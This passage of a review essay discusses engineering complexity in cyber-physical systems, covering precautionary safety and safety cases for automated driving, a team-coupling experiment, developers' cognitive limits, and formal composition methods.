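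For example, suppose a car passes a row of parked vans at 50 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 kilometres an hour. At 40 kilometres an hour it needs about 13 metres and stops in time. The sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind the vans, so a car that responds only to what it detects won't slow down in advance. A precautionary car slows down because its developers know how often people step out from behind vans. If this happens once in 100,000 hours and the norm permits one such collision in ten million hours, the car has to avoid 99 out of 100.

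Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2022) derive a driving policy from field data using statistical confidence limits. When data are scarce, the limits are wide, which favours cautious driving. Developers can extend what the car does as evidence accumulates. A later poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, describes doing the risk assessment in the car, where it can account for outside conditions and the car's current abilities.

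The most complete version is *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues. They simulate a car that may hit a jaywalking pedestrian while another vehicle follows close behind. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely, so the two risks have to be weighed together. They report that the car drives more safely when the criteria distinguish several levels of injury. The demonstration is useful, but it covers only two types of collision in a simulation. A year earlier, Gyllenhammar and colleagues had listed scaling the approach to a complete driving system as an open problem.

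Precautionary safety partly avoids the problem of listing every situation by having developers list losses instead. There are far fewer kinds of loss than ways of causing one, and a category for "other" losses makes the list complete, but it does not show how often those other losses will happen. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that crash statistics can help bound the probability of rare events, though they accept that some have yet to happen. The statistics also come mostly from human drivers, and automated cars may fail in ways that people do not.

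### Learned components and newer standards

Machine learning makes this evidence harder to obtain, because developers train a network on examples instead of specifying each response. The 2018 supervisor paper notes that engineers cannot review such a network like ordinary code and have no formal requirements to verify it against. In the same year, Törngren and Grogan raised the problem of how a network behaves on data unlike its training set. One of Törngren's May 2026 slides, based on his 2021 HiPEAC article, still describes AI as opaque and "brittle", with "no real understanding".

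This description is out of date for the strongest general-purpose models, which by late 2026 have solved long-standing mathematical problems and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Törngren acknowledges some of the change in a spare slide titled "The (narrowing) AI gap". His concern about opacity is still more accurate, since a network with billions of parameters is hard to inspect however well it performs. A safety case also needs evidence about a particular network in a particular car, which success at mathematics doesn't provide.

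The slides cite three standards documents that go beyond the faults covered by ISO 26262. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that ISO/TS 5083 suggests quantitative risk criteria but gives only general guidance on methods. Despite ISO/PAS 8800, they consider safety cases for complex systems with learned components an open challenge.

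### A new safety case for each release

In the May 2026 slides, Törngren proposes adapting DevOps to safety by generating a new safety case with every software release. Engineers would keep a common model of the system's architecture and related information, including dependencies between parts. If a team changed the brake software, for example, it could use the model to find the affected requirements, tests and assumptions and renew only those. Data from vehicles in use would help engineers plan later releases.

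Gyllenhammar and colleagues show how engineers might divide the argument for this purpose. They place a model of the car's current situation between perception and path planning. As long as the interfaces stay valid, a team can update its pedestrian statistics without redoing the safety work on perception. They also link these models to the operational design domain, so that engineers re-evaluate the models when the domain changes.

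If a thousand cars drive around the clock and receive new software every week, they accumulate 168,000 hours on each version. If there are no failures, those hours support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 56,000 hours, which is nearly 180 times weaker than a claim of one in ten million hours. Most of the confidence in a new release therefore has to come from evidence reused from earlier versions, from simulation, and from the argument that the change has not affected anything else. An unrecorded dependency, such as the one between cruise control and traction control, would undermine that argument.

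Törngren's term for the remaining difficulty, on his slide, is the 'residual risk ("completeness") challenge'. Engineers can update every part of a safety case and still miss a hazard that nobody included in the model. Monitoring the fleet may reveal the hazard sooner, but possibly through an accident. A car may also leave its operational design domain before it detects the change, for example by driving into sudden fog. Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect the residual risk to decrease with testing and operational experience, but say some will always remain.

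## What the analysis asks of design methods, and how it was received

A safety case can miss a hazard because nobody included it in the model, and the people who build the model have limited memory, time and knowledge of each other's fields. Törngren and Sellgren therefore study the developers and their engineering software (the CIPS) as well as the product, and ask where the developers and software lack capacity.

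The consequences that Gürdür and Törngren list include systems that are hard to understand and predict, unmet requirements, and projects that run over time and budget. Overruns are common. *Collaboration and complexity* (Grogan and de Weck, 2016) cites US government figures showing that 47 of 134 major defence programmes between 1997 and 2009 exceeded their budgets by enough to trigger action in Congress. But the studies it draws on also attribute overruns to funding problems, unrealistic estimates and strategic misrepresentation of costs. An overrun alone is therefore weak evidence that a project was too complex for its developers.

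### Six limits of the developers

In their summary of the chapter, Gürdür and Törngren list six limits but don't say which facet of complexity each one relates to. The pairings and examples below are an interpretation.

- Human memory runs into size. Nobody can keep the 14,000 connections of Scania's 2013 vehicle in mind, so each engineer knows a small part well and the rest in outline.
- Bounded rationality means that people decide with limited time and information and settle for what seems good enough. Together with biases, it does most harm under uncertainty. A team that has spent a year on a camera-based design may underestimate how often the car will meet fog.
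- Communication barriers come largely from heterogeneity. "Stable" means to a control engineer that disturbances die out, and to a programmer perhaps that the software doesn't crash.
- People's ability to capture information limits what they can do about unintended behaviour. If nobody notices that one control unit heats its neighbour, nobody writes it down.
- Information management becomes harder with change. A supplier revises a brake unit, and the test team carries on with the old data sheet.
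- Interoperability barriers arise when engineering tools cannot exchange data. Much of this is incidental complexity, since nothing about braking requires two programs to store the weight of a disc in incompatible files.

The remaining facet, dynamics and structure, strains memory and judgement, because few people can work out in their heads how several feedback loops behave together. Companies can remove some of these limits, for example by replacing incompatible tools, but they have to work around others, such as human memory.

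### What coupling costs a team

Grogan, Törngren's later co-author, had already measured one part of the problem in a study with Olivier de Weck at MIT. They recruited thirty volunteers, mainly from MIT's graduate engineering programmes, and put them in ten groups of three. In each task the volunteers moved sliders on a screen until every output reached its target range. Hidden linear equations connected the sliders to the outputs. Each slider affected one output in an uncoupled task, but in a coupled task the sliders affected several, so correcting one output disturbed the others.

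People did some tasks alone. In others, two or three people each controlled some of the sliders and saw some of the outputs. They could talk but not see each other's screens, and the software showed no numbers that would have let them calculate the answer.

The median time for a task with four coupled variables was 106 seconds for one person, 341 for two and 653 for three. Across all tasks, each additional variable lengthened an uncoupled task by 31 per cent and a coupled one by 185 per cent. Grogan and de Weck fitted a model in which the time for a coupled task is proportional to 2.85^N × n^1.45, where N is the number of variables and n the number of people. Going from one person to three therefore multiplies the time by 3^1.45, or about 4.9, and the total working time, summed over the three people, by about 15. By their estimate, collaboration accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the time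 a trio took and about 90 per cent of its total working time.

They were surprised that the number of people multiplied the time by about the same factor regardless of the number of variables. They suggest this may be because the team structure was fixed, whereas real companies arrange teams to suit the problem.

Collaboration had almost no chance to help in this experiment. One person could do every task alone, no one had special knowledge, and the screens prevented the sharing that real design offices encourage. Grogan and de Weck therefore treat the extra effort they measured as an upper limit for real teams. No coupled task had more than four variables, and they have only ten results for the largest task with three people. The results show that dividing a tightly coupled problem can take much more effort, but they don't show how much more it takes at a carmaker, which has to divide the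 work because one engineer cannot design a whole car.

A computer can solve four linear equations instantly once somebody supplies them, since the standard method takes about 2N³/3 operations for N equations, or about 43 for four. People spent most of their time finding out how the variables were connected and telling each other. This supports the case for shared engineering tools, though engineers often lack the equations for side effects such as heat and vibration.

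### The six measures

Törngren and Sellgren conclude that developers can no longer rely only on architectures and skilled people, or on approaches centred on processes, models and tools. They reason that tight integration creates interfaces and interrelations everywhere, and each needs explicit attention. Each approach falls short by itself. Skilled engineers forget things. An architecture can keep two programs apart but cannot stop heat from passing between the computers they run on. A process can require a review without specifying what reviewers should look for, and a tool analyses only what somebody has entered.

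Gürdür and Törngren describe six proposed measures in a sentence or two each. Software comes first because it critically affects the properties of the finished system and methods for developing it on a large scale are falling behind. The second measure is to find cheaper ways to manage interfaces, which exist between people, tools and documents as well as between components. New architecting methods should cope with uncertainty and trade-offs, and organisations should make integration an explicit task. Computer-aided engineering systems should assist people. Finally, engineers need a broader education that continues throughout their careers.

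As stated, most of these are directions for work, and no result could prove them wrong. The entry on software describes a problem more than it proposes a measure. The entry on computer assistance is the most specific, since the summary names tools for visualisation, traceability, change management and automated analysis. To test one of these, researchers could give two groups the same design change, provide only one with a traceability tool, and count the affected parts each group misses. Grogan and de Weck suggest a similar test, in which teams repeat the slider tasks with a common display and researchers compare their times with the original ones.

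An architecting method can be tested once somebody writes it down, as Mohan and colleagues did with ATRIUM, their process for recording design assumptions. Organisational measures can be tested too. In *Coordination and complexity*, a study from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, Wöhr, Uhri and colleagues use an experiment to examine how often designers who work separately should integrate and verify their parts. Education is harder to test because its effects take years to appear and companies change much else in the meantime.

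In *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*, Törngren and Grogan reduce the programme to three calls: more awareness of complexity and better training, research on the foundations of the field, and collaboration across disciplines and industries. These calls are even broader than the six measures, but the paper is more precise about what the foundations lack.

### The composability gap

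Engineers have good theories for combining parts, but each covers only some aspects of the whole. Törngren and Grogan mention several of these theories. Engineers use scheduling theory to check whether programs that share a processor will meet their deadlines. To predict how a feedback loop will behave, they combine transfer functions, which describe how a part's output responds to its input. They use reliability theory to combine the failure rates of components. A real design has to meet all these kinds of requirements at once and allow for side effects and dependencies, and there is no comprehensive theory for doing that.

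Suppose a brake computer has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and engineers add a second one as a backup. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is one in 100 million. But if they share a power supply with a one in a million chance of failing, losing both is about a hundred times more likely. The reliability formula is correct, but whether the computers are independent depends on the wiring, and perhaps on how hot the compartment gets. The backup also sends messages over the car's network, so somebody has to redo the timing analysis. If messages now arrive later, the control engineer has to check the braking loop again.

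Engineers manage this today by passing results between specialists until nothing important changes. Törngren and Grogan expect the difficulty to grow because future systems will reconfigure themselves in use. For example, when trucks from different makers form a convoy, nobody has tested that exact combination beforehand, so the trucks' own systems would have to verify that it is safe.

People are also part of the combination. Törngren and Grogan give the example of "level 3" automated driving, in which the car drives but a person must take over when asked. They reported in 2018 that leading companies had abandoned it for level 4, where the system handles its own fall-back manoeuvres. Level 4 removes the reliance on human attention, which engineers find hard to predict, but requires the machine to do more.

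### Who has used the account

Some of the work that applies the analysis comes from Törngren and his colleagues. In a paper presented at the NordDesign conference in 2018, he and Gürdür, then a colleague at KTH, apply the six limits to an imagined fleet of self-driving taxis. They take twelve steps that other researchers had proposed for combining systems thinking with design thinking, and say which limits each step might ease. For example, storytelling among engineers, officials and passengers is meant to lower communication barriers, and charts of the whole system are meant to reduce how much people have to remember.

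Gürdür and Törngren test none of this, and some of the matches are doubtful. For example, they expect a discussion of the system's boundaries to help with interoperability barriers. Such a discussion may help people agree on who needs which data, but it will not enable two programs to read each other's files.

Törngren also helped edit the special issue of *Designs* that carried his paper with Grogan. The reprint has five editors, including Törngren, Gürdür Broo and Elena Fersman, who was also at KTH. The issue shows that he could bring researchers together on the subject, but it is not an independent assessment of his analysis.

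The search service Scinapse lists 68 citations for *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*. The count does not show how many of these come from colleagues or how many are only passing mentions.

*Challenges in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), by Gesmann, Fischer and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is a clearer case of outside use. It cites the paper with Grogan to explain how tightly coupled mechanical, electrical and software parts create complexity. It cites the 2018 chapter for the point that engineers often depend on undocumented knowledge and informal conversations, which makes decisions hard to trace. It takes descriptions of problems from both works but does not test the chapter's limits or try out its measures.

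### The Karlsruhe review and survey

Gesmann and colleagues searched the Scopus database for work published between 2019 and 2024 and found 978 entries. Screening by title, abstract and full text left 36, and following citations added 14. They extracted 54 challenges from these 50 publications. Complexity was by far the most frequently cited, followed by interoperability, heterogeneity and modelling.

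The review is not fully independent of Törngren, since his two texts are among its 50 sources. Both predate the search period, so they were presumably found through citations. But two texts are too few to have put complexity at the top.

The group then surveyed people who develop cyber-physical systems. Of 61 participants, 20 completed the questionnaire, all of them in Germany. They rated 15 challenges from the literature, and 19 of the 20 said that complexity was often or always relevant. Eighteen said the same of multidisciplinarity and of the need for specialist expertise, but only nine said so of modelling. Gesmann and colleagues did not design the survey to be representative.

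Almost any engineer could agree that complexity is a challenge, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence for Törngren's particular analysis. An earlier, open question about participants' main challenges is more informative. They mentioned security most often, but they also named incompatible tools and interfaces, and poor communication between disciplines, which correspond to two of the chapter's six limits.

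The practitioners also reported using many of the chapter's measures, including mixed teams, training, early system models, simulation and standard communication protocols. Companies therefore already do much of what Törngren and Sellgren recommend, but these reports don't show how well it works.

### Simplification and formal composition

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whose definition of composability Törngren and Grogan use, also starts from the limits of human cognition. He argues that because people cannot handle all the properties of a real system, they should build models that keep only the properties relevant to a given question. This is compatible with Törngren's view that a system has to match the essential complexity of its environment, since a simple model can describe a complex machine. The risk is that a model may leave out a property that turns out to matter. For example,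 a model of a car's network can omit temperatures until a hot component starts to fail.

Ledinot (2021), of the French technology company Thales, shares much of Törngren's diagnosis in *CPS Engineering*. He expects engineering to fall further behind the complexity of products, although he says that engineers have so far delivered good systems in the end, often late and over budget. He has some connection to Törngren's network, since he cites a report from Platforms4CPS, the EU project for which Törngren blogged.

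Ledinot's remedies are much more mathematical. He concentrates on verification and relies heavily on contracts, which state what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. For a drone, he plans to verify four subsystem models separately, including their continuous physics. He would then reduce each model to a finite set of conditions, such as "motor A has failed" or "the wind exceeds the limit", and check the four reduced models together. This makes the combined check manageable, but the result depends on having kept the right conditions. He reports that four years of part-time work on a small version took surprising effort, which supports Törngren's concern about cost.

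Bakirtzis's doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021), addresses the composability gap. He considers the problem of building larger models from smaller ones "largely solved" within a single formalism, such as one for requirements or one for physical behaviour. The harder problem is relating models of requirements, behaviour and architecture to each other. He uses category theory for this, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through their relationships instead of their internal structure. An engineer first draws subsystems as boxes and connections as wires, then assigns a behaviour to each box. The mathematics determines how the behaviours combine, and contracts restrict the system to safe behaviours.

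This narrows the gap that Törngren and Grogan describe, because it gives engineers a formal way to move between kinds of models they usually connect by hand, but it doesn't close it. Bakirtzis sets out to relate three kinds of model, and none of them is a model of cost or availability. A proof about a diagram also covers only the wires drawn in it. If heat passes between two components that the diagram leaves unconnected, the proof remains valid for the diagram but may be wrong about the machine.

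Imre Horváth of Delft University of Technology puts more weight on how the systems themselves are changing. *Designing next-generation cyber-physical systems* (2023), a position paper that he says includes untested personal opinions, lists this change and the uncertainty it brings among the main reasons design is difficult. The 2018 chapter draws on his earlier work for two of its facets, so his agreement with Törngren on uncertainty is not independent support. Horváth sorts systems into five generations, from machines with fixed control programs to future ones that might set their own goals. He expects the next generation to adapt itself during use, and a later one to evolve from one stable arrangement to another. Engineers would then have to repeat or automate proofs like those of Bakirtzis and Ledinot whenever a system changed its own structure.
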